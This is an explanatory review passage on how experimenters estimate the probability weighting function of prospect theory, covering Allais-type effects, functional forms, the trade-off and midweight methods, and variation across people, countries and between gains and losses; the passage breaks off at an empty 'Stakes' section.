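# Laboratory estimates of the probability weighting function

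## What is a probability weighting function, and why is it hard to measure?

A probability weighting function converts the stated probability of an outcome into the weight that outcome gets in a person's choice. It is part of prospect theory, the theory of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, and of several related models in economics. The function, written w(p), runs from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. For a person who weighted outcomes by their stated probabilities, w(p) = p, which is a straight diagonal line. Laboratory estimates since the early 1990s have mostly found a curve that lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for large ones. Experimenters can't observe this curve directly and have to infer it from choices between gambles. Those choices also depend on how much people value the money, so any estimate of w has to separate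 the two influences.

### Why weights cannot simply equal probabilities

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A prospect is a gamble with stated outcomes and probabilities. For example, the prospect (4000, 0.8; 0) pays $4,000 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.8v(4000), where the value function v(x) gives the subjective value of an amount x and v(0) = 0.

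In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised choice problems in which people often violate this rule. One is the common-ratio problem. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) illustrates it with a version by Kahneman and Tversky. People first choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. They then choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, which are the same two options with the chance of winning divided by four. Many people take the sure $3,000 in the first problem and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

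No value function can make both choices fit expected utility. Taking the sure money implies v(3000) > 0.8v(4000). Dividing by four gives 0.25v(3000) > 0.2v(4000), so the same person should prefer the $3,000 prospect again. If weights w(p) replace the probabilities, the two choices together require

w(0.8) < v(3000)/v(4000) < w(0.2)/w(0.25).

With w(p) = p, both outer terms equal 0.8, so no value lies strictly between them. Any power function, such as w(p) = p², also makes the two terms equal. The curve has to give an 80% chance much less weight than certainty, but a 20% chance nearly as much weight as a 25% chance. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec (1998) appeals to the common intuition that certainty feels very different from a coin toss, while one chance in a million feels much like two in a million.

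How often people choose this way depends on the problem. Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 experimental designs from 39 articles and found the common-ratio effect in 85 of them, no effect in 43 and the reverse effect in 15. The effect was more likely when the experimenter scaled the probabilities down sharply, when the middle prize was close to the top prize, and when the prizes were large and hypothetical.

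Noise is a further reason for doubt, since people often choose differently when they meet the same problem twice. Suppose someone follows expected utility but makes a random error of constant size in valuing each prospect. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, so error affects more of the choices in the second problem and the split moves toward 50-50. Fewer people then choose the $3,000 option in the second problem than in the first, even if w is linear. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 online participants for amounts instead of choices. In one task, participants gave the sure sum that was as good as the risky prospect. In the other, they gave the sum that, at the scaled-down probability,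 was as good as the scaled-down prospect. Expected utility without error requires the same answer to both, and participants' answers did not differ systematically in the common-ratio direction.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that comparing average valuations is itself biased unless people are risk neutral. They prefer a stricter test, which is whether the majority choice switches between the two problems. Errors of the kind just described can pull a majority toward one half but not past it, so such a switch is evidence against expected utility. Kahneman and Tversky's original result meets this test, since 80% took the sure $3,000 and 65% then took the $4,000 prospect. Of the 143 designs, 41% show the same switch and 7% show the reverse. In the choice data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the figures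 are 10% for each. The stakes may explain part of the difference. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person with a nonlinear weighting curve on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, only 383 produced the switch, and in all of those the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. The common-ratio problem therefore provides decent evidence that weights are not linear everywhere, but little evidence about the shape of the whole curve.

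### Decision weights and the role of rank

Most laboratory estimates use the version of the theory that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, cumulative prospect theory. For a prospect (X, p; Y) that pays X with probability p and Y otherwise, with X larger than Y and neither of them a loss, the value is

V = w(p)v(X) + [1 − w(p)]v(Y).

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount c that the person finds exactly as good, so v(c) = V.

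The number that multiplies each outcome's value is its decision weight. The better outcome gets w(p), and the worse one gets the remainder, 1 − w(p), which generally differs from w(1 − p). Assigning weights by rank in this way prevents a gamble from being valued below its worst outcome. Suppose w(0.5) = 0.42 and v(x) = x. If each probability were weighted separately, (101, 0.5; 100) would be worth 0.42 × 101 + 0.42 × 100, or about $84, although it never pays less than $100. With rank-based weights, it is worth $100.42. We can rearrange the formula as v(Y) + w(p)[v(X) − v(Y)], where the person is sure of at least Y and w(p) is the weight on the chance of getting X instead.

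Most studies report an inverse-S shape, which is concave at first, then convex, and usually crosses the diagonal from above. Tversky and Kahneman derive it from diminishing sensitivity, the principle that a change matters less the further it lies from a natural boundary. Probability has two such boundaries, impossibility and certainty, so raising the chance of a prize from 0 to 0.1, or from 0.9 to 1, matters more than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4.

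*Probability and Risk*, a review by Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012), describes such a curve by its curvature and elevation. Curvature is how much the curve flattens in the middle. A person with a strongly curved function treats a 40% chance and a 60% chance almost alike. Elevation is how high the curve lies overall. For gains, a higher curve means the person is more attracted to gambling. The two features can vary separately, so a person may be quite insensitive to probability and still be either optimistic or pessimistic.

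### The formulas

Four formulas recur in the literature.

| Formula | w(p) | What the parameters do |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky-Kahneman | p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ) | γ = 1 gives the diagonal; lower values in the usual range give a stronger inverse S and also shift the crossing point |
| Goldstein-Einhorn | δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ] | γ governs curvature (lower is flatter in the middle); δ governs elevation (higher is higher) |
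| Prelec, one parameter | exp[−(−ln p)^α] | α governs curvature; the crossing stays at 1/e, about 0.37 |
| Prelec, two parameters | exp[−β(−ln p)^α] | α governs curvature; a higher β lowers the curve |

The Goldstein-Einhorn formula is also called "linear in log odds" because it makes the logarithm of w/(1 − w) a straight-line function of the logarithm of the event's odds, p/(1 − p), with slope γ and intercept ln δ. The Tversky-Kahneman formula has no separate parameter for elevation. Prelec calculated that its curve crosses the diagonal at 0.34 when γ is 0.61 and at 0.38 when γ is 0.69.

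Prelec derived his formula from a condition on preferences called compound invariance. Suppose someone finds $10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of $30,000 equally good, and also finds a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000 equally good. Requiring two successes in a row to win squares every probability. If this person finds some amount x for sure as good as a 1/4 chance of $30,000, compound invariance requires that they also find a 1/4 chance of x as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. Together with the common-ratio effect and some regularity assumptions, this condition implies that w has the two-parameter form with α below 1. In the one-parameter form, α is the slope of the curve at the crossing point, so one can read it off a graph.

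### The 1992 estimate

Tversky and Kahneman's estimate came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each of whom attended three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. A computer showed a prospect beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the prospect and each amount. A second list, with more closely spaced amounts, narrowed the range. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest sure amount the student accepted and the highest the student refused. All the choices were hypothetical. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by arguing that paid and unpaid subjects had behaved much alike in earlier work.

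The raw answers already show that attitudes to risk change with probability. The median student valued a 1% chance of $400 at $12, three times its expected value, and a 99% chance of $400 at $377, which is $19 below its expected value. Fehr-Duda and Epper describe the same switch, from risk seeking at small probabilities to risk aversion at larger ones, in Swiss students and in a representative sample of German-speaking Swiss adults. They point out that the switch occurs at many levels of payoff, whereas a value function with both convex and concave stretches could produce it at a single level.

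Tversky and Kahneman then fitted their formula and a power value function to each student separately. For gains, the median γ was 0.61 and the median exponent of v was 0.88. With γ = 0.61, the formula gives w(0.1) = 0.19 and w(0.9) = 0.71, so a 10% chance of the better prize is weighted as if it were nearly twice as large, and a 90% chance as if it were about a fifth smaller. Prelec's one-parameter curve with α = 0.65, the value he plots for comparison, gives 0.18 and 0.79, so the two formulas nearly agree at 10% but differ noticeably at 90%.

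The median estimates also reproduce the common-ratio choices. They give w(0.8) = 0.61 and w(0.2)/w(0.25) = 0.90, and v(3000)/v(4000) = 0.78 falls between the two, as the inequality requires.

People with this curve overweight some unlikely outcomes and underweight others, depending on how the outcome ranks in the prospect. Fehr-Duda and Epper suspect that users of the theory often miss this. In a prospect with three outcomes, a 10% chance of the best one has a decision weight of 0.19, and a 10% chance of the worst one has 1 − w(0.9), or 0.29. A 10% chance of the middle one, with a 45% chance of each of the others, has a weight of only w(0.55) − w(0.45), or about 0.05.

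### The identification problem

Prospects with a single nonzero outcome are the simplest to present to people, but no amount of data from them can separate w from v. A person prefers (X, p; 0) to (Y, q; 0) when w(p)v(X) > w(q)v(Y). Raising both sides to any positive power k preserves the inequality, so the pair w^k and v^k predicts the same choices and certainty equivalents as the pair w and v. And w^k is still a proper weighting function, equal to 0 at 0 and to 1 at 1.

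For example, Gonzalez and Wu (1999) fitted a strongly curved value function, v(x) = x^0.49, and a Goldstein-Einhorn weighting function with δ = 0.77 for elevation and γ = 0.44 for curvature. At p = 0.5 the terms in γ cancel, so w(0.5) = 0.77/1.77 = 0.435. The certainty equivalent c of a 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing, satisfies c^0.49 = 0.435 × 100^0.49, so c = 100 × 0.435^(1/0.49), or about $18.

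Raising both functions to the power 1/0.49 makes the value function a straight line, v(x) = x, and changes w(0.5) to 0.183. The predicted certainty equivalent is 0.183 × 100, again about $18. The first pair of functions describes a person who values each extra dollar less than the last and mildly underweights an even chance, while the second describes a person who values every dollar equally and gives an even chance a weight of less than a fifth. The direction of the distortion can also change. The first weighting function gives a probability of 0.1 a weight of 0.23, more than double the probability, while the second gives it 0.048, less than half.

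Adding a second nonzero outcome distinguishes the two accounts. For (100, 0.5; 50), the first gives a value of 0.435 × 100^0.49 + 0.565 × 50^0.49 = 8.00, equivalent to a sure amount of about $70. The second gives a sure amount of 50 + 0.183 × 50, or about $59. The observed median was $70. The predictions differ because the value of this prospect is a sum, and raising each term of a sum to a power is not the same as raising the whole sum to that power.

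The separation is not always so wide. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment gave median certainty equivalents of $36 for (100, 0.5; 0) and $71 for (100, 0.5; 50). A straight value function with w(0.5) = 0.36 fits the first answer and predicts $68 for the second, only $3 off, because the value function in their data is nearly straight. Individual answers are very noisy compared with a gap that small. When the students valued the same prospect in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55. So even an experiment with the right prospects may not separate w from v precisely for any one person.

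Choosing a formula can hide the difficulty but does not remove it. Tversky and Kahneman called the estimation of their own model "problematic", because assuming a formula mixes the test of the theory with a test of that formula. Prelec's algebra shows that if v is a power function with exponent σ and w has his two-parameter form, the certainty equivalent of (X, p; 0) is X × exp[−(β/σ)(−ln p)^α]. A researcher can estimate α from such prospects, but can estimate only the ratio of β to σ, not their separate values. Fitting the one-parameter version to the same answers gives a definite value for σ only because that version sets β to 1 in advance.

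## How can the curve be measured without assuming its shape?

A fitted curve can take only the shapes its formula allows. Some researchers in the 1990s fitted power functions, which cannot produce an inverse S. Others later fitted formulas that produce only an inverse S, as van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) point out in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes towards Risk and Ambiguity*. From 1996 on, experimenters developed questions that avoid this problem. Some show whether w is concave or convex over a given range, whatever the value function is. Others measure the value function first and then use it to find individual points on w.

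### Ladders of choices

*Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* (Wu and Gonzalez, 1996) starts from another of Allais's problems, the common-consequence problem. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If an 89% chance of $1 million is added to both options, most people switch to the one that now pays $1 million for sure. Under expected utility, the addition adds the same value to both options, so it should not change anyone's choice.

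A ladder is a series of such problems in which the added chance grows from one rung to the next. Let the safer prospect pay Y with probability q and the riskier one pay X with probability p, where X is larger than Y and p is smaller than q. On each rung, both prospects gain the same extra chance c of winning Y. With rank-based decision weights, their values are

safer: w(q + c)v(Y)

riskier: w(p)v(X) + [w(p + c) − w(p)]v(Y).

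Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of the safer prospect:

[w(q + c) − w(p + c)]v(Y) − w(p)[v(X) − v(Y)].

Only the term [w(q + c) − w(p + c)]v(Y) changes from rung to rung. The bracketed difference is the rise of the curve over an interval of fixed width, which moves right as c grows. Where w is concave, this rise shrinks as c grows, so fewer people should choose the safer prospect. The opposite holds where w is convex. The value function enters only through constants, so its form does not matter.

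In one of the 1996 ladders, 105 people chose between a 7% chance of $200 and a 5% chance of $240, and 62% took the safer $200 prospect. When a 30% chance of $200 was added to both prospects, the share choosing the safer one fell to 35%. When a 90% chance was added instead, the share was 61%. An extra two percentage points of probability therefore mattered more near 0 and near 1 than around 36%. Tversky and Kahneman's median curve gives this increment a weight of 0.024 near 0, 0.010 around 36% and 0.047 near 1. Together with their median value function, it correctly predicts the majority choice in all three cases.

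Noise explains this pattern less easily than the common-ratio effect. Under expected utility, the gap in value between the two prospects is the same on every rung, so a random error of constant size would leave the choice shares unchanged. Larger errors on some rungs would not explain the pattern either, because the majority preference reverses twice.

In *Common Consequence Conditions in Decision Making under Risk*, Wu and Gonzalez (1998) added a ladder with the opposite prediction. They moved probability from the middle prize to the top prize, so the sliding interval now favored the riskier prospect. If the weighting curve is an inverse S, the share choosing the safer prospect should rise and then fall. Among University of Chicago undergraduates choosing between prospects with prizes of $100 and $280, that share rose from 49% to 85% and then fell to 68%, with 58 or 59 students on each rung.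 A general taste for risk in the middle of a ladder could explain the $240 result but not this one.

The 1996 ladders place the change from concave to convex at a probability of about 0.40, and the examples in the 1998 paper place it between 0.25 and 0.40. The 1996 tests also showed significant curvature away from 0 and 1, so special treatment of impossibility and certainty can't fully explain the curve's shape. Wu and Gonzalez found only one earlier common-consequence experiment, by Starmer in 1992, that they considered inconsistent with this shape.

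Ladders show how the curve bends but not how high it lies. A curve that is first concave and then convex can lie entirely below the diagonal, in which case people would underweight small probabilities too. The choice shares also describe groups, and an individual's curve may look different. To learn the curve's height and how it looks for individuals, an experimenter needs to measure points on w.

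### Measuring value first

In *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, Abdellaoui (2000) obtained points on each person's probability weighting function, w, in two steps. The first step uses the trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe introduced in 1996 to measure a value function without knowing w.

Suppose someone compares (x, 0.5; 0) with (20, 0.5; 10), and the experimenter varies x until the two prospects are equally good. Say this happens at $32. The experimenter then replaces the $20 with $32 and repeats the question, and this time the answer is $45. The two answers imply

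w(0.5)[v(32) − v(20)] = [1 − w(0.5)][v(10) − v(0)]

w(0.5)[v(45) − v(32)] = [1 − w(0.5)][v(10) − v(0)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so v(32) − v(20) = v(45) − v(32). The unknown w(0.5) is the same in both lines, so it drops out. Four more questions might extend the sequence to $59, $74, $90 and $107, giving seven outcomes from $20 to $107 separated by six equal steps in value. Raising w and v to the same power would generally make these steps unequal, so the questions also remove the ambiguity that comes from that transformation.

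The second step varies a probability instead of an amount. The person compares $59 for sure with a prospect that pays $107 with probability p and $20 otherwise. If the two are equally good at p = 0.6, then

w(0.6) = [v(59) − v(20)] / [v(107) − v(20)] = 3/6,

because $59 lies three of the six steps up. If $32 for sure is as good as the same prospect with p = 0.1, then w(0.1) = 1/6, or about 0.17. The five intermediate outcomes give five points on the curve, at heights of 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6. The experimenter fixes the weights in advance and finds the probabilities that go with them.

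Measuring the curve without assuming its shape takes many questions. Qiu and Steiger (2009), in *Understanding the Two Components of Risk Attitudes*, mostly followed Abdellaoui's method and elicited six outcomes and five probabilities. They used bisection, a series of choices in which each answer halves the range where the point of indifference can lie, rather than asking for amounts directly. Each participant made about 96 choices, including consistency checks.

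Abdellaoui's experiment had 40 subjects. Their value functions were concave for gains and convex for losses, and their weighting functions agreed with earlier parametric estimates. The weighting functions also met two conditions called lower and upper subadditivity, which express diminishing sensitivity near impossibility and near certainty. These conditions are slightly weaker than an inverse S because, as Wu and Gonzalez note, a curve with a small convex stretch inside its concave part can still satisfy them.

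For losses, w gives the weight of the larger loss, so a higher curve makes a gamble less attractive, whereas for gains it makes one more attractive. Abdellaoui found that the curve was higher for losses than for gains, which means that people in his experiment gave a stated chance of the largest loss more weight than the same chance of the largest gain. He measured the value function v for losses separately, without assuming a formula for it, so this difference does not come from an assumed curvature of v.

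*Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006), a later comparison of formulas, lists the Goldstein-Einhorn parameters for Abdellaoui's gains as 0.60 for curvature and 0.65 for elevation. It also reports that when Abdellaoui's subjects met 24 of the choices a second time, they changed their answer in 19% of cases. In most of the experiments that Stott collected, the rate was between 10% and 30%. Bisection ends with options that are almost equally good, where even a person with stable preferences will often switch. In Qiu and Steiger's experiment, the repeated choices came near the end of each series, and participants reversed 30% of them.

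Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function in Medical Decision Analysis*, took the same approach with medical outcomes instead of money. Stott lists a curvature of 0.55 and an elevation of 0.82 for their data, which again gives an inverse S. The agreement suggests that the shape is not specific to money. Despite the 2000 paper's title, Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn (2020), in *All at Once!*, class the procedure as semi-parametric, meaning that it uses a formula for the value function but none for w.

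The parameters in Stott's tables translate into the following weights, shown beside those of Tversky and Kahneman's median curve.

| Data | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, certainty equivalents | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function*, ladders | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Abdellaoui, trade-off method, gains | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Bleichrodt and Pinto, medical outcomes | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

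The three later rows use the Goldstein-Einhorn formula, so they also assume a shape for the curve. But for Abdellaoui, the formula only connects points that he had already measured without assuming a shape. All four curves overweight a 10% chance and underweight a 90% chance.

Qiu and Steiger got different results. They classified the curves of 124 students in Jena by comparing the lowest and highest measured points with the diagonal. Of these students, 81 had convex curves, lying below the diagonal at both ends, and only 19 had an inverse S. Qiu and Steiger name the stakes as the main difference from Abdellaoui's experiment. His outcomes ran from $200 to $4,000, and theirs from €1 to about €5. One comparison between two laboratories can't establish that the stakes explain the different results, but it shows that the trade-off method doesn't automatically produce an inverse S.

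### How errors travel along the chain

Each answer in the trade-off method becomes part of the next question. Kpegli and colleagues object that the method treats the answers as exact, so an error in one carries over to all later ones. They add that the method has people compare two risky prospects, which is harder than comparing a risky prospect with a sure amount.

A single wrong answer can distort the whole measured curve. One participant's outcomes in Qiu and Steiger's data were 20, 37, 47, 57, 67, 77 and 87, where the first gap is 17 and the others are 10. Suppose that this person's value function is a straight line, that he weights probabilities correctly, and that the 37 is a slip for 30. The analysis places 37 one sixth of the way from 20 to 87 in value, but its true position is 17/67, or about a quarter of the way. The participant will therefore find 37 for sure as good as a 25% chance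 of 87 (otherwise 20), and the experimenter will record w(0.25) = 0.17. The remaining points will be w(0.40) = 0.33, w(0.55) = 0.50, w(0.70) = 0.67 and w(0.85) = 0.83. Because of the slip, the measured curve lies below the diagonal throughout, although the participant's true weighting function is the diagonal itself.

If the first answer had been too low, the curve would have come out too high. Random errors therefore partly cancel in a median over many people, but they can badly distort one person's curve. Qiu and Steiger measured the probability with a weight of one half in two ways, using different pairs of outcomes from the same sequence. Both medians were 0.5, but a typical participant's two answers differed by 0.11. Abdellaoui's fitted curve reaches a weight of one half at a probability of 0.67, only 0.17 away from the diagonal, so the method can detect a distortion of that size much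 more reliably in a group than in one person.

Errors in a common direction would be more serious, and payment could cause them. Participants who know that their answer will become a prize in a later question, and that one question will be played for real, have a financial incentive to overstate it. Van de Kuilen and Wakker, who also used chained questions, consider this unlikely. Their participants made only choices and never saw the indifference values the computer inferred, so they would have had to work out how later questions depended on those values. In a questionnaire afterward, none of the 64 participants in the analysis showed awareness of the chaining.

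### The midweight method

Van de Kuilen and Wakker's own procedure, the midweight method, needs a shorter chain of trade-off questions. It uses only three outcomes equally spaced in value, which two trade-off answers are enough to find, and all the remaining questions measure w. By their count, 11 points of indifference give nine points on the weighting curve, whereas Abdellaoui's procedure gives five from the same number.

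The median answers from their experiment illustrate the method. The three outcomes were €60, €92.25 and €123. Each participant answered both trade-off questions twice, and the experimenters used the averages to reduce error. The step in value from €60 to €92.25, written s, equals the step from €92.25 to €123.

- €92.25 for sure was as good as a 62% chance of €123, otherwise €60. The sure amount is worth s more than €60, and the prospect is worth w(0.62) × 2s more, so w(0.62) = 1/2.
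- A 62% chance of €92.25, otherwise €60, was as good as a 43% chance of €123, otherwise €60. Now w(0.62) × s = w(0.43) × 2s, so w(0.43) = 1/4.
- A 62% chance of €123, otherwise €92.25, was as good as an 82% chance of €123, otherwise €60. This gives s + w(0.62) × s = w(0.82) × 2s, so w(0.82) = 3/4.

Two further questions of the same kind gave w(0.29) = 1/8 and w(0.91) = 7/8. An experimenter can keep halving the gaps, for example to examine one part of the curve in detail.

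The method leaves fewer places for errors to enter, but the probabilities still form a chain, because the questions for one quarter and three quarters use the answer for one half. An error in the middle outcome also affects every point. If €92.25 were 55% of the way up in value instead of halfway, the true weight of a 62% chance would be 0.55 and that of a 43% chance about 0.30, so the measured curve would be too low.

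The resulting curve lay below the diagonal at every measured point, so it was not an inverse S. A 29% chance got a weight of only 0.125. Of the 64 Amsterdam students in the analysis, 62.5% had mostly convex curves, 25% had mostly concave ones, and the rest fitted neither description. This classification, which van de Kuilen and Wakker took from Bleichrodt and Pinto, has no category for an inverse S, but the median points show no overweighting of small probabilities. In a second experiment, 41 students bet on the temperature in Eindhoven instead of on dice. The same method, combined with each student's own probabilities for the temperature, gave an inverse S that crossed the diagonal at about 0.3.

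The trade-off answers in the dice experiment are hard to reconcile with its convex curve. Participants were indifferent between a 25% chance of €92.25, otherwise €30, and a 25% chance of €60, otherwise €40. If the value function is a straight line, as the nearly equal spacing of the three outcomes suggests, then w(0.25) × 32.25 = [1 − w(0.25)] × 10, and w(0.25) is 0.24. The midweight questions imply a weight below 0.125 for the same probability. These are medians, not one person's answers, but small errors in the chain are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. People seem instead to have weighted the same probability differently in the two kinds of question.

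Van de Kuilen and Wakker call probability weighting "a volatile phenomenon". They suggest that keeping the outcomes fixed while the probabilities varied may have drawn attention to the probabilities and so weakened the inverse S. They still regard the inverse S as the prevailing finding, and count about 50 studies that support it.

Other procedures avoid chained questions, in which one answer determines a later question. Gonzalez and Wu (1999) estimated the value and weighting functions from certainty equivalents without assuming a formula for either, but they needed a large amount of data from each person. Kpegli and colleagues propose collecting at least two certainty equivalents for each probability and estimating a separate weight for each probability. Their statistical model allows for an error in every answer. It also requires an assumed formula for the value function, so an error in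 that formula can still affect the estimated weights.

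## How much does the curve vary between people, between gains and losses, and with the stakes?

A median curve can hide large differences between people, so Gonzalez and Wu designed their 1999 experiment to measure a full curve for each participant. Ten people each gave certainty equivalents for 165 prospects, which combined 15 pairs of outcomes with 11 probabilities. Gonzalez and Wu treated w at each probability, and v at each amount of money in the prospects, as a separate unknown. A computer algorithm then alternated between the two functions. It began by holding a provisional v fixed, in which case each certainty equivalent c of a prospect (X, p; Y) implies a weight:

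w(p) = [v(c) − v(Y)] / [v(X) − v(Y)].

Since 15 prospects share each probability, the algorithm found the one weight that best fitted all 15 answers. It then held the weights fixed and adjusted v, repeating both steps until the fit stopped improving.

### Individual curves

With the Goldstein-Einhorn formula, individual estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.89 for curvature and from 0.21 to 1.51 for elevation. The median answers gave 0.44 and 0.77. At p = 0.5 only elevation matters, so the weight participants gave an even chance ranged from 0.17 to 0.60. With elevation set to 1, a curvature of 0.15 gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.42 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.58, so the person hardly distinguishes them. A curvature of 0.89 gives weights of 0.12 and 0.88, close to the probabilities themselves. All ten participants had a curvature below 1, so their curves all bent in the same direction.

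The differences in elevation are less certain than those in curvature, because the estimates of elevation and of the exponent of v had a correlation of −0.98. A higher weighting curve and a more strongly curved value function have nearly opposite effects on the answers. If the elevation is raised from its median estimate of 0.77 to 1, and the exponent is lowered from its median of 0.49 to 0.41, the predicted certainty equivalent of (100, 0.5; 0) stays at $18. The prediction for (100, 0.5; 50), the prospect meant to distinguish the two functions, rises only from $70 to $72. Few people answer consistently to within $2, so two participants with quite different estimated elevations may weight probabilities in the same way.

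The trade-off method avoids this problem because it measures v before w. When Qiu and Steiger used it in Jena, most students had convex curves. Of the 124 students, 15 had the opposite of an inverse S, underweighting small probabilities and overweighting large ones, and 4 had concave curves. The concavity of students' value functions was almost unrelated to the convexity of their weighting curves (rank correlation −0.04). This suggests that mistakes in the sequence of outcomes did not cause most of the differences between students, because such mistakes bend both measured functions the same way and should have made the correlation clearly positive.

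Qiu and Steiger's results from Jena may differ from Gonzalez and Wu's 1999 results for ten participants partly because of how Qiu and Steiger classified curves. The lowest point they measured on each curve was the probability with a weight of 1/6. A person with a curvature of 0.5 and an elevation of 0.4, both well within Gonzalez and Wu's ranges, overweights every chance below about 14% but needs a 20% chance to reach a weight of 1/6, and so would be classified as convex. The Jena data can't show how many of the students classified as convex also overweighted small chances.

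### Types of people

Researchers have also asked whether people fall into distinct groups. A finite mixture model assumes a small number of types, each with its own value and weighting functions. It estimates each type's parameters and share of the sample together, and gives each person a probability of belonging to each type. Fehr-Duda and Epper describe a 2010 study they did with Adrian Bruhin, which fitted such a model to three data sets from Swiss and Chinese students. About 20% of the students had nearly linear weighting and value functions, so they chose roughly as if maximizing expected value. The other 80% had inverse-S weighting functions.

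In *Rationality on the rise*, Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) put 27% of 153 students in Beijing in the near-linear group. For small gains, this group had a curvature of 0.86 and a value exponent of 1.00, while the remaining 73% had a curvature of 0.23 and an exponent of 0.43. The pooled estimate of curvature for the same prospects was 0.32, which describes neither group well.

The near-linear group may be a feature of student samples. Fehr-Duda and Epper fitted Prelec's two-parameter formula to their two Swiss samples, 118 students and 308 adults. The curvature parameter α, where lower means a flatter middle, was 0.51 for the students and 0.42 for the adults. The parameter β, where lower means a higher curve, was 0.96 for the students and 0.87 for the adults.

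| Sample | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss students | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Representative Swiss adults | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Fehr-Duda and Epper fitted a mixture model to the adults and found two groups with strongly curved functions that differed mainly in elevation. They found no linear group, even when they allowed for more than two types. They conclude that people in the general population differ in degree. The adults took part online, so the setting may account for some of the contrast with the students, but a researcher who applied the student estimates to the adult population would still underestimate the appeal of a small chance of a prize.

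L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) made the largest comparison of individuals in *All over the map*, collecting certainty equivalents from 2,939 students in 30 countries, with real payment adjusted for local prices. They used Prelec's formula and assumed that the value function is a straight line, apart from a kink at zero. By their estimates, 82% of the students had an α below 1 for gains, and only 12% had one between 0.9 and 1.1. That 12% isn't directly comparable with the 20% and 27% from the mixture models, because L'Haridon and Vieider assumed that α varies smoothly from person to person and so could not have detected any separate group.

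Every country's average curve for gains had an α below 0.9, and only Nigeria's was below 0.5. The height of the curve varied more visibly. The American curve crossed the diagonal at about 0.3, as in much of the earlier literature, but the curves for poorer countries such as Ethiopia and Nicaragua stayed above it past the midpoint, so the average student there was willing to gamble on an even chance. L'Haridon and Vieider checked whether this was because the students were unusually privileged, and found similar attitudes in a representative sample of rural Ethiopians. These estimates assume a straight value function, so any curvature in v would show up as a lower weighting curve. When L'Haridon and Vieider dropped this assumption, most of the difference between countries remained in w.

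Even so, differences between countries explained only a little over 30% of the variance in α for gains and 13% of the variance in β, so most of the differences in elevation are between people in the same country. Personal characteristics explained very little more. Women's α was 0.09 lower than men's, and students with better grades had a slightly higher α. Fehr-Duda and Epper, citing two earlier experiments, describe women as weighting probabilities more pessimistically than men. L'Haridon and Vieider also find this for gains, but the difference is smaller than the one in α.

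Training could also matter. In a 1996 study that Fehr-Duda and Epper cite, professional options traders priced prospects tied to stock values at their expected value. The traders may have learned to do this, or people who already do it may be more likely to become traders.

### Gains and losses

A high curve means optimism about gains but pessimism about losses, because for losses w(p) is the weight on the larger loss. The same weight can therefore make a person avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. If v is a straight line and w(0.5) = 0.4 for both gains and losses, a 50% chance of winning €20 is worth €8, so the person would rather have its expected value of €10 for certain. A 50% chance of losing €20 is only as bad as a sure loss of €8, so the same person would rather take that gamble than pay €10.

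If the curve is an inverse S for both gains and losses, attitudes to risk reverse between gains and losses and again between low and high probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern. L'Haridon and Vieider's estimates from all 30 countries show it clearly, with an α of 0.60 and a β of 0.91 for gains, and 0.64 and 0.94 for losses. With these values, a one-in-eight chance of winning €20 is worth about €4.90, nearly twice its expected value of €2.50, and a one-in-eight chance of losing €20 is as bad as a sure loss of about €4.40. The average student would therefore choose the chance of winning over a sure €2.50, but would pay more than €2.50 to avoid the chance of losing. When the probability is seven in eight, the chance of winning is worth about €15.30 and the chance of losing is as bad as a sure loss of about €15.40, against an expected €17.50. The average student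 would then prefer a sure gain of €17.50 to the chance of winning €20, but would risk losing €20 to avoid a sure loss of €17.50.

The difference between the average curves for gains and losses is statistically significant but has little practical importance. Abdellaoui, by contrast, found a higher curve for losses. Individual countries departed from the average more for losses than for gains. Guatemala's loss curve was almost linear, while Cambodia's and Nigeria's were extremely flat in the middle. People in poorer countries again tended to be more willing to take risks, but this pattern was less consistent.

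In experiments on losses, researchers can hardly take participants' own money, so L'Haridon and Vieider, like Fehr-Duda and colleagues in Beijing, gave them an endowment that they could lose money from. Participants who saw the endowment as a windfall may have treated a "loss" as a smaller gain. Risk attitudes reversed between gains and losses, which suggests that most participants did not do this, since people who considered only the final amounts would have had no reason to change their attitude to risk.

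### Stakes

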